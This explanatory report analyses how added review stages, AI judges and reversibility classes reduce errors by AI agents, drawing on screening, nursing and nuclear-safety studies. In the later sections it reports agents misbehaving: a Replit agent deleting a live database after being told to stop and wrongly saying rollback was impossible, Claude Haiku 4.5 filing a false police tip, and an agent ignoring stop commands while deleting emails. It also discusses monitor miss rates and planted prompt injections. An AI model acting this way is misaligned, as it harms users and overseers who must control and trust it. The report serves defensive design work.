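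*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, suggests why nurses check this way. The hospital wanted two signatures, staff were short of time, and a primed check produced both quickly. Some nurses also thought a full check of a familiar medicine was pointless. One, whose patient's dose had not changed for three shifts, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She is probably right most of the time, but if Wednesday's check missed an error, nurses who rely on that check will repeat the error, much as courts repeated the findings that Harris County judges had copied from prosecutors.

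In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, researchers planted errors in a simulated drug round, so they knew exactly what the staff should have found.

| Planted error | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Expired drug | 63% |
| Name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record | 60% |
| Patient had a recorded allergy | 55% |
| Wrong strength or form of the drug | 55% |

The name mismatch closely resembles the online shop's mistake, and four in ten participants missed it even though both names were in front of them. The typical participant carried out only one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. People may look harder for errors in a simulation than on an ordinary shift, so they might catch fewer on a real ward.

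### Effort, influence and reluctance to disagree

The English screening study comes closest to isolating the effect of seeing an earlier answer, but it can't show why the answer mattered. A reader who sees that a colleague recalled the patient may find the same shadow more suspicious than she otherwise would. She may stop searching sooner because the decision seems obvious, or she may disagree but not want to overrule him.

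Some evidence suggests that whether a reviewer agrees with an earlier answer depends on who gave it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first opinion. The two readers agreed more often when the first was more experienced, and less often when the second was. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.4.

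This could be reluctance to contradict a senior colleague, or a sensible judgment that the colleague is more likely to be right. The records don't show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, so the study can't separate the two. It found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers they detected. But it had only 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs of readers, and it did not count cancers that appeared between screenings, so it could easily have missed a harmful effect.

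De Vries and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which incorrect suggestions from an AI system swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and swayed the least experienced most. Few people would worry about offending software, so an earlier answer can mislead a reviewer even when there is no colleague to contradict. These radiologists may still have trusted the system as a kind of expert, however.

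The earlier answer can even be the reviewer's own. In the Capital Jury Project, 30% of jurors had settled on death and 19% on life before hearing any evidence in the punishment phase. Foglia reports that most early supporters of death never changed their minds, and attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing opinion. But some may just have found the new evidence unconvincing.

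Hoffmann's interviews give the clearest descriptions of reluctance to disagree. One juror who wanted a death sentence eventually joined the others in voting against it. He was tired and thought they might know more than he did. "How can everyone else be wrong?" he asked. A woman who wanted more time before voting for death said that other jurors called her "spineless" and "gutless". Jurors argue face to face and are under pressure to agree, so they probably find it harder to hold out than a mammogram reader who works alone and can let someone else settle a disagreement.

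The evidence is weakest on whether people try less hard because they expect someone else to check. The jurors described how responsible they felt, not how carefully they had weighed the evidence, and the nurses who cut their checks short also blamed staff shortages and familiar doses. An experiment could measure this by giving reviewers identical cases with known errors and telling only half the reviewers that a colleague would check their work. Another could show every reviewer the same earlier answer but tell only some of them that it came from a senior colleague. If those reviewers privately noticed as many errors as the others but reported fewer, they would be holding back rather than failing to see the errors.

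## When an extra review stage reduces error and when it does not

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses she catches. Her own catch rate doesn't measure this, because even a very good reviewer adds nothing if she misses the same errors he does. The arithmetic below shows how much of an extra stage's benefit is lost to shared mistakes and reduced effort, and how many false alarms the stage adds.

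### Independent and correlated errors

Call a reviewer's miss rate m, and suppose that any reviewer can stop an action alone. A wrong action then gets through only if every reviewer misses it. If their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely, the miss rates multiply. With n reviewers the combined miss rate is:

mⁿ

If each misses 20%, two reviewers let through 4% of wrong actions and three let through 0.8%.

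Errors are seldom independent, because some wrong actions are harder to spot than others. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same actions. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the chance that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the share of wrong actions that both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent. Shared errors can add at most m × (1 − m) to it, and r is the fraction of that maximum they do add. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the two reviewers let through 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of wrong actions, three times the independent figure. The second reviewer misses 20% of all wrong actions but 60% of those the first reviewer missed.

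Nuclear safety engineers have used an equivalent formula for over forty years. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, explain that the standard handbook sets r at 5% for "low" dependence between two human actions, 14.3% for "moderate" and 50% for "high". The handbook gave no evidence for these values and recommended revising them. Yang and Park estimated r for eight pairs of actions by students running a simulated reactor, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about a separate reviewer.

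*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which covers a related nuclear method, says that analysts should normally assume at least moderate dependence for a second person checking the same work and at least high dependence for a third. The rule applies only to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters. If each checker would miss 20% of errors alone, the rule implies that the second misses 31% of the errors that reach her and the third misses 60%. Together the three let through about 3.8% of errors, compared with 0.8% if their misses were independent.

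The Dutch mammogram programme suggests that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The counts in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* give 866 cancers found during screening or before the next round. The first reader missed 250 of them (29%), and both readers missed 168 (19%). Two readers who each missed 29%, with independent errors, would both have missed only 8%. If the two readers were equally good, the correlation between their misses was about 0.54, even though neither could see the other's decision.

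### Common causes

Reviewers can miss the same error because they look at the same incomplete record, read the same misleading summary or lack the same piece of evidence. Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes.

Suppose the online shop's agent writes 900 emails about the wrong customer, and reviewers see only each email and the record the agent opened. The email and record match in 100 cases, but something looks odd in the other 800, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of those. One reviewer misses 100 + 80 emails, or 20% of the 900. Two reviewers both miss 100 + 8, or 12%, the same result as m = 0.2 and r = 0.5. A third reviewer catches about seven more. Adding more reviewers who see only the same information will not catch the remaining 100.

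Engineers describe this with the beta factor, the share of one component's failures that come from a shared cause. Here it is 100 out of 180, or 56%, and the combined miss rate cannot fall below the beta factor times m, which is 11%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to audits of AI agents. It reports that, under the safety standard IEC 61508, electronic systems of deliberately different design are expected to have beta factors of roughly 0.5% to 5%. With a beta factor of 5%, the shop's minimum combined miss rate would be 1%.

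The beta-factor model sorts errors into two kinds, those every reviewer misses and those each reviewer might catch. Difficulty could instead vary smoothly, with each wrong email having its own chance of getting past a reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that both models can fit the same results for two reviewers yet give different predictions for larger groups. The table applies their comparison to m = 0.2 and r = 0.5.

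| Reviewers | Independent errors | Common cause | Difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

Someone who has tested only pairs of reviewers therefore can't predict what a panel of nine would miss. Under either account, though, one extra reviewer whose errors were fully independent would do about as well as seven or more similar ones, because two independent reviewers miss only 4%. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat full independence as an ideal that real reviewers don't reach.

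Missing evidence probably explains much of the correlation in the mammogram figures. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that only 20% to 25% of cancers found between screenings are visible on the earlier mammogram, even to reviewers who know what happened later. If a quarter of the 162 such cancers in the Dutch programme were visible, counting only those would lower the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.2. A third reader could not find the remaining cancers on the same images.

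Giving the work to different people doesn't necessarily remove a common cause. Whaley and Kelly say that a shared mindset can survive a change of crew and a long delay, and that new information is the most reliable way to break it. The information has to be something people can't explain away. In their example, operators at a shut-down reactor might disbelieve instruments showing that the coolant level is falling, but if it keeps falling, the pumps start to malfunction and alarms sound, which forces the operators to reconsider.

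In the Harris County cases, a live hearing would have supplied the new information. Software review has a similar problem when an AI reviewer has no separate statement of what a program should do. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), such a reviewer "checks the code against itself, not against intent". *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics check code, charts and final output. In 41 sessions, every critic approved work that the user then rejected, typically because the critics lacked information such as what the user had meant to ask for. The paper estimates that adding another critic as effective as the last one would reduce the share of bad results that get through from 7.9% to only 6.7%.

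Adding a different kind of check can reduce error more than adding another of the same kind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% and an AI judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, about what would be expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% shared far more of their misses. Each check must also catch enough errors on its own, and the rules missed 53% on unfamiliar cloud-computing tasks.

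Yang also found that improving one check does not always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud computing lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count of misses, but they caught nothing that had got past both the original rules and any three of the AI judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, yet it caught a few that three judges had let through. The shop should therefore test an extra reviewer on errors that the existing reviewers missed to find out how much she adds.

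### Reduced effort and Sagan's argument

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer works equally hard whether or not someone else is checking. Evidence from jurors and nurses suggests, but does not prove, that people sometimes relax when someone else is. If knowing about the other check raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 40%, two independent reviewers let through 16% of errors, barely better than the 20% that one careful reviewer lets through. At r = 0.5 they let through 28%, more than one careful reviewer would.

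The break-even point depends on how strongly the reviewers' misses are correlated. Two independent reviewers catch more errors than one careful reviewer as long as each misses less than about 45% of errors. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, each must miss less than about 31%. A fairly modest loss of care can therefore cancel the benefit of a second reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

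The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader version of this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure for three reasons. An extra guard might be working with the attackers and could defeat the whole force from inside, which is a common cause failure. Guards might shirk because they expect colleagues to act. Managers who feel better protected might also take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

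*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same journal, shows how much the shirking argument depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models in which each added guard lowers effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming guards succeed or fail independently.

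| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% of current level | Lose 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, a second guard helps, and the collapse comes only when more guards are added. Bunn finds that collapse implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless. He adds that nobody had published data on how strong the shirking effect is.

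Bunn also argues that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and a larger force might stay and fight. A traitor who would be disastrous in a force of five might not be in a force of twenty. A larger force can also ensure that nobody does a critical job alone. But Bunn gives Sagan some further support by noting that sites that expand in a hurry may overwork their guards, lower their hiring standards or cut training. A company that suddenly needs hundreds of people to review its agents' actions could easily do the same.

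Apostolakis (2004) goes further in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, saying that redundancy as Sagan discusses it has little relevance to nuclear security. Guards differ from reviewers because they must fight together and an attacker chooses when to test them. But the point about shirking seems to apply better to reviewers than to guards, since a reviewer who skims usually faces no danger from her own mistake.

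Later models partly support Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force as it grew. Common causes of failure made extra guards counterproductive and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone didn't make the system backfire. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, concludes that free riding can make a larger team less reliable, unless a small relaxation of effort saves each member so much work that nobody relaxes further. These results follow from the models' assumptions, and neither study measures how much real people relax their effort.

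The Dutch mammogram study has good field data, but it compares the results of two readers with those of the first reader alone, who knew a second would follow. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. If they would read more carefully, the study overstates what the second reader adds.

### False alarms

Extra review stages also stop harmless actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. She stops 8 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of her refusals are right. Most of her refusals are wrong even though she is fairly accurate, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

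What a second reviewer does to these numbers depends on how the shop combines the two decisions. It can let either reviewer veto an action, or it can stop an action only when both object. If f is the share of harmless actions that each reviewer wrongly stops, the results for independent reviewers are:

| Rule | Share of harmful actions let through | Share of harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
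| One reviewer | m | f |
| Either can veto | m² | 2f − f² |
| Both must agree to stop | 2m − m² | f² |

For correlated reviewers, replace m² with m² + r × m × (1 − m), and f² with f² + r × f × (1 − f). With m = 20%, f = 2% and the same r for both kinds of error, the 10,000 actions come out like this:

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped | Share of refusals that are right |
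|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.0 | 200 | 4% |
| Either can veto, independent | 9.6 | 396 | 2% |
| Either can veto, r = 0.5 | 8.8 | 298 | 3% |
| Both must agree, independent | 6.4 | 4 | 62% |
| Both must agree, r = 0.5 | 7.2 | 102 | 7% |

A second veto nearly doubles the false alarms if the reviewers are independent. The first reviewer stops 25 harmless actions for each harmful one, but the second stops about 122 more harmless actions for each additional harmful one. That ratio is the same when the correlation between reviewers is r = 0.5, because the correlation halves both the extra catches and the extra false alarms. Whether a second veto is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful action compared with delaying a harmless one.

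The agreement rule, by contrast, almost eliminates false alarms when reviewers err independently, but it lets through 3.6 harmful actions instead of 2. Adding this kind of stage therefore increases missed errors even if every reviewer stays just as careful. When the reviewers' errors are correlated, that increase is smaller, but far more false alarms remain.

### Veto and agreement rules in practice

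Under the Dutch mammogram programme's veto rule, either reader could recall a woman for tests. The second reader found 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms, or about 6.5 false alarms per extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. This ratio rose much less than in the agent example, partly because cancer is far more common among screened women than harmful actions are in that example.

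Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses an agreement rule that blocks an action only if two AI checks both object to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that examines the riskier actions, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

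The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the false alarms and released about 11% of the real oversteps that the filter had caught. The 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate, but this may be a sensible trade for a tool that people would switch off if it interrupted them constantly. Still, the second stage can only make a miss more likely, and someone who hears only that two stages check each risky action might assume the opposite.

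Capital review combines both rules. Any stage can block an execution, but within one stage, Texas post-conviction review, a prisoner such as Melissa Lucio usually has to persuade both the trial judge and the Court of Criminal Appeals. Requiring the prisoner to persuade another judge as well can't catch more wrongful sentences, though it may prevent some mistaken reversals.

A third option is to ask another reviewer to decide only when the first two disagree. If all three are independent and equally good, this catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions and stops about 12 harmless ones, both better results than a single reviewer achieves. The third reviewer has to look at only about 395 of the 10,000 actions. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, both results move back towards those of a single reviewer.

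When two readers disagree about a mammogram, many breast screening programmes refer the case for further review. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, followed 815 women at one centre whose readers had disagreed. Review meetings recalled 312 of them, of whom 40 had cancer. A veto rule, under which one reader's concern is enough for a recall, would have recalled all 815. Not recalling the other 503 carries a possible risk, since two earlier studies found that women cleared at such meetings were more likely to develop cancer before their next screening than women whom both readers had cleared at once. The disagreement was itself a warning sign. An organisation that lets a third person overrule one reviewer's objection to an AI system's action could therefore record the objection and check the action again later, if it can still undo the action.

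## Sorting an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Even the people running an agent may not know whether they can undo what it has done. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to stop making changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

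A year later, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, a delay they called "unacceptable". They then found the tip in the website's records,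 where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

### Reversibility and severity

Losing a live database can ruin a business, but Lemkin was able to reverse the loss. Anthropic could not have taken back the false tip once an officer had read it, even though the tip did almost no harm. If a detective had questioned a neighbour because of it, deleting the form entry would not have undone the questioning. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact", which describes their severity and not whether anyone could reverse them.

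A reviewer who looked only at irreversible actions might have let the agent delete Lemkin's database, knowing that the rollback feature existed, while one who looked only at severe actions might have ignored a web form. Some reversible actions also do lasting harm before anyone reverses them. If an agent takes a hospital's appointment system offline for an afternoon, staff can restore every record, but some patients will have missed their treatment. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the same point about actions that people can compensate for. They propose sorting an agent's actions by reversibility and want companies to use these classes alongside limits based on severity.

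### Five reversibility classes

In Waghmare and Sufi's method, a program compares each tool call with a list of written rules before the call runs and gives it a class from R0 to R4. A tool call is one use of a software tool by an agent, including arguments such as the file to edit or the person to email. The examples in the table come from the online shop.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
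|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Read a customer's order history |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone | Edit an address when the shop keeps old versions |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Place an order that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee |
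| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change an employee's access rights |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effects or compensate for them | Never act without approval | Email a customer's details to the courier |

The class describes what happens if the call works as requested, so it doesn't cover faulty tools. A call with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them.

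The shop's $180 refund is harder to classify. It is probably R2 if the shop has agreed in advance to absorb losses of that size, and R3 if someone has to get the money back from the recipient.

Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without needing anyone else to step in.
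3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change may meet only the first condition. The shop's address edit meets all three when the agent makes it, but if the shop's system sends new addresses to the courier each evening, the edit is restorable only until then. The third condition also explains why the email to the courier is R4 even if the shop can delete the message later.

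Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for side effects. If an edit triggers an automatic notification, they class the call by the edit alone. This keeps ordinary office work out of R4, but an outsider can learn as much from a notification as from an email. The researchers accept that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

A single database tool can look up one order or delete every order, depending on the command the agent gives it. So Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a starting class based on the broadest thing it can do, then lower the class for particular kinds of call. A rule that lowers the class has to describe a safe call precisely, because a command with no obviously dangerous word in it can still be dangerous. For example, a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can also run functions that change data.

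Sometimes even the arguments don't contain enough information to classify an action. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, gives the example of a command that runs a script. Whether the command is harmless or dangerous depends on the script's contents, so Cursor uses an AI classifier that can open files in the project before it decides. Waghmare and Sufi use fixed rules instead of an AI model at this step, which makes their program's decisions easier to predict and check, but they don't claim it can reliably classify arbitrary code.

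A call that matches no record or trusted label gets R4. If the call is harmless, someone loses a little time approving it, but if a harmful call runs as R0, the damage may be permanent. Anthropic's instructions to the model that contacted the police used the opposite default. They listed some forbidden actions and left the rest open. With R4 as the default, the model would have had to stop at the tip form even if nobody had thought about forms. This default also creates more approval requests, and people who get too many may start approving them without reading.

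### How reliable are the classes?

Waghmare and Sufi have published a registry that classifies 536 tools on 20 servers. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for connecting agents to software. Of these tools, 333 (62%) are in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21%) in R4. These classifications are draft judgments that the researchers wrote and checked with AI assistance.

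MCP already lets a tool's developer attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data or deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could find them. These classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools (25%), and were higher for 85 and lower for 33. If an agent had to ask for approval before any action classed R2 or above, 20 tools that need approval under the registry would run without it under the hints. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint but are classed R4 in the registry. Another 41 tools would need approval under the hints but not under the registry.

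Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because no combination of hints maps to R2. The comparison also can't show which side is right, because nobody has established the correct class for each tool.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the registry's tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and lower for 6. This was a weak test of the classes, because he helped to write the paper and 139 of his ratings were an AI system's proposals that he approved in batches. Some of the proposals were wrong, including one that put a browser search tool in R0 even though it has an option to save the results to a file.

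The 50.7% is lower than it would be for a random selection of tools, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match to about 74%. The disagreements are concentrated in the middle of the scale:

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
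| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Sufi put 30 of the 31 R1 tools in a higher class. By default, the program asks for approval from R2 upwards, so an agent could use those 30 tools without asking under the registry's ratings but would need approval under Sufi's. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change, who could carry out the recovery and whether to allow for possible failures. Two companies could easily differ on these assumptions too, and so class the same tool differently.

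The program also passed all 738 checks of whether it applied its rules correctly. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks don't test whether the rules themselves are right.

### Small steps that add up to something permanent

An agent can do something irreversible through steps that each look harmless. The shop might accept the loss of one wrong $180 refund, but a hundred of them cost $18,000. The order of steps can also matter. Reading a customer's file changes nothing, and neither does opening a web page, but an agent that reads the file first can put details from it into the web address it requests, which gives the data to the website's owner. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible step early in a task can also limit the corrections possible later.

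To catch combinations like these, Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks what an agent has done during a session. Once the agent has read any data, a "session guard" raises to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless all the destinations are on an approved list.

They tested the guard on recordings of 2,158 runs from two public benchmarks, all by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark's designers had planted an attacker's instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action that carried it out. They then worked out which calls each rule would have stopped for approval.

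| When the agent must ask | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| When the session guard requires it | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard stopped 11 more attack actions than the rule about changing data, with nine more requests. This apparently excellent result depends on the choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible way to send data out. If the guard treats fetching as ordinary reading, it stops only 18 attack actions, the same number as the rule.

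All 11 also came from tasks in a simulated workspace in Slack, an office chat service. In the ordinary chat tasks, the guard made 47 requests instead of 34, an increase of 38%. It made four fewer in another set of office tasks, so the overall increase was only nine. A company whose agents mostly do chat work should therefore expect a larger increase than the overall figure.

Nobody reran the agents with the guard switched on, so the recordings show where an agent would have had to stop, but not whether a person would have refused the request or what the agent would have tried next. The comparison also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to an action.

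Session tracking catches risky sequences, but it doesn't limit how much an agent can do in small amounts. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for this purpose. Each action a gets a score ι(a) between 0 (fully reversible) and 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent keeps a running total:

total after t actions = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches a limit that a person has set, the agent must stop and get permission to continue. With a limit of 5, an agent could take 50 actions that score 0.1 each, or 5 fully irreversible ones. It must also show its planned actions and how much of the limit they would use, so that a person can step in before the agent reaches it.

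Groups of agents also have a shared budget. Sahoo designed the scheme for military agents and gives the example of eight surveillance drones that each have a budget of 5 and share a budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group would have to stop while many of the drones were still within their own limits.

The idea is sensible, but Sahoo demonstrates it only on an invented mission. The budget also depends on somebody choosing good scores. Adding up scores won't reveal a dangerous combination of actions that each score 0, such as reading a private file and then fetching a web page. A limit of 5 also allows several fully irreversible actions before the agent has to stop, so the shop would need a separate rule for actions like its email to the courier.

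Stopping an agent can take too long. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. It kept going when she sent stop commands from her phone, and it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down. An Australian telecoms firm had a similar problem with software that kept sending out repair technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. A limit on deletions or call-outs per hour would have reduced the damage in both cases without anyone having to react quickly.

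### Ways to make actions easier to reverse

Companies can often make an action reversible instead of adding a reviewer. The simplest method is a snapshot, a copy of the data that the system saves before the agent changes anything. With soft deletion, the system hides a deleted record and erases it only after a set period, perhaps 30 days. Either method would probably have preserved the Meta director's emails.

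Waghmare and Sufi let a company lower an action's class to R1 if it takes a snapshot first. The company must state what it saves, how it would restore the data and how long it keeps the copy. If the snapshot fails, the action goes back to its original class. A snapshot of a file can't lower the class of a payment, a change to access rights or a disclosure to outsiders.

In the recorded runs, snapshots hardly reduced the number of approval requests. Only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions, and 14 of those were in runs with planted attacks. In the ordinary runs, requests fell from 1,904 to 1,903. Snapshots could help much more where agents mainly edit private files.

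Messages need a different method, because keeping a copy of an email doesn't help once someone has read it. An agent can write a draft for a person to send. Software developers already work this way with pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they become part of the main program. According to TinyFish, GitHub's cloud agent by default can't mark its own pull request as ready or merge it, though administrators can turn off that restriction.

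Delayed sending holds a message for a few minutes or hours so that someone can cancel it. Unlike an approval point, it lets the message go out if nobody intervenes, so it protects only against mistakes that someone notices in time. If the shop delayed its email to the courier by an hour but nobody checked it against the original complaint, the courier would still receive the wrong customer's details.

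When an action can't be undone exactly, a company can plan a compensating transaction, a further action that makes up for the first. Since the 1980s, database engineers have used a version of this called a saga, in which they split a long job into steps and give each step its own compensating action. If the shop reserves an item, charges the customer and then finds that no courier is available, it compensates for the steps in reverse order, refunding the charge and then releasing the item. The result is acceptable but not identical to the original state, since the customer may still have seen the charge on a bank statement.

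Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for such a sequence before it lets an agent act. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1, based on relations between tools that a person has written down in advance. A step that only compensates loses points for what it fails to restore. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

reversibility score = lowest score of any step in the undo sequence

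The program blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. If cancelling a flight costs a fee and the person who wrote the rules counts that as a loss of 0.3, the score is at most 0.7, however many perfect undo steps are added, and the agent can't book the flight. This rule is much stricter about single irreversible actions than Sahoo's budget, but it doesn't add up the small losses from actions that each pass.

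Kang and colleagues tested the program with six AI models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks. The program raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four models scored 0.11 to 0.18 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

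A likely explanation is that blocking irreversible actions helps an agent that would often have got them wrong and hinders one that would usually have got them right. Kang and colleagues treat this only as a possibility. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so the program may have stopped some harmful mistakes without improving the scores. Still, the retail results show that blocking irreversible actions outright can keep an agent from finishing many useful tasks, because those tasks end with one.

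### When undoing fails or erases someone's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo methods on real software. They first tried three ways to remove an agent's edit from a text file, which a colleague had sometimes edited afterwards. The results were the same for all four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the two versions |
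|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, so it would have passed every time on a test that checked only for that. The safer methods sometimes left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix. If the shop's agent changes the wrong customer's address on Monday and that customer adds a new phone number on Tuesday, restoring Monday morning's record fixes the address but deletes the phone number.

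The researchers found similar problems in Git, a system that programmers use to record versions of their code. The registry classes saving a set of changes, called a commit, as R1 because a standard command reverses it. The command worked in ordinary cases. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. And if a colleague had made another commit since the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. A check that blocked the command unless the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

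SQLite, a common type of database, behaved in much the same way. Deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also erased a row that someone else had since added to it. In one type of table, the deletion left an empty internal table behind. The database's own rollback command did nothing for changes to existing data, because the tool had made each change final before the agent could react. Restoring saved copies of the old values worked, as long as the undo command first checked that nobody had since changed the same row.

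Even "close tab" can't be classed correctly from its name alone, because whether unsaved text can be recovered depends on the browser and the page. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor that saved nothing, while all three recovered it if the page saved the text after every keystroke. The researchers used two short drafts for each combination and ran the browsers in different ways, so the results don't show that one browser is generally safer.

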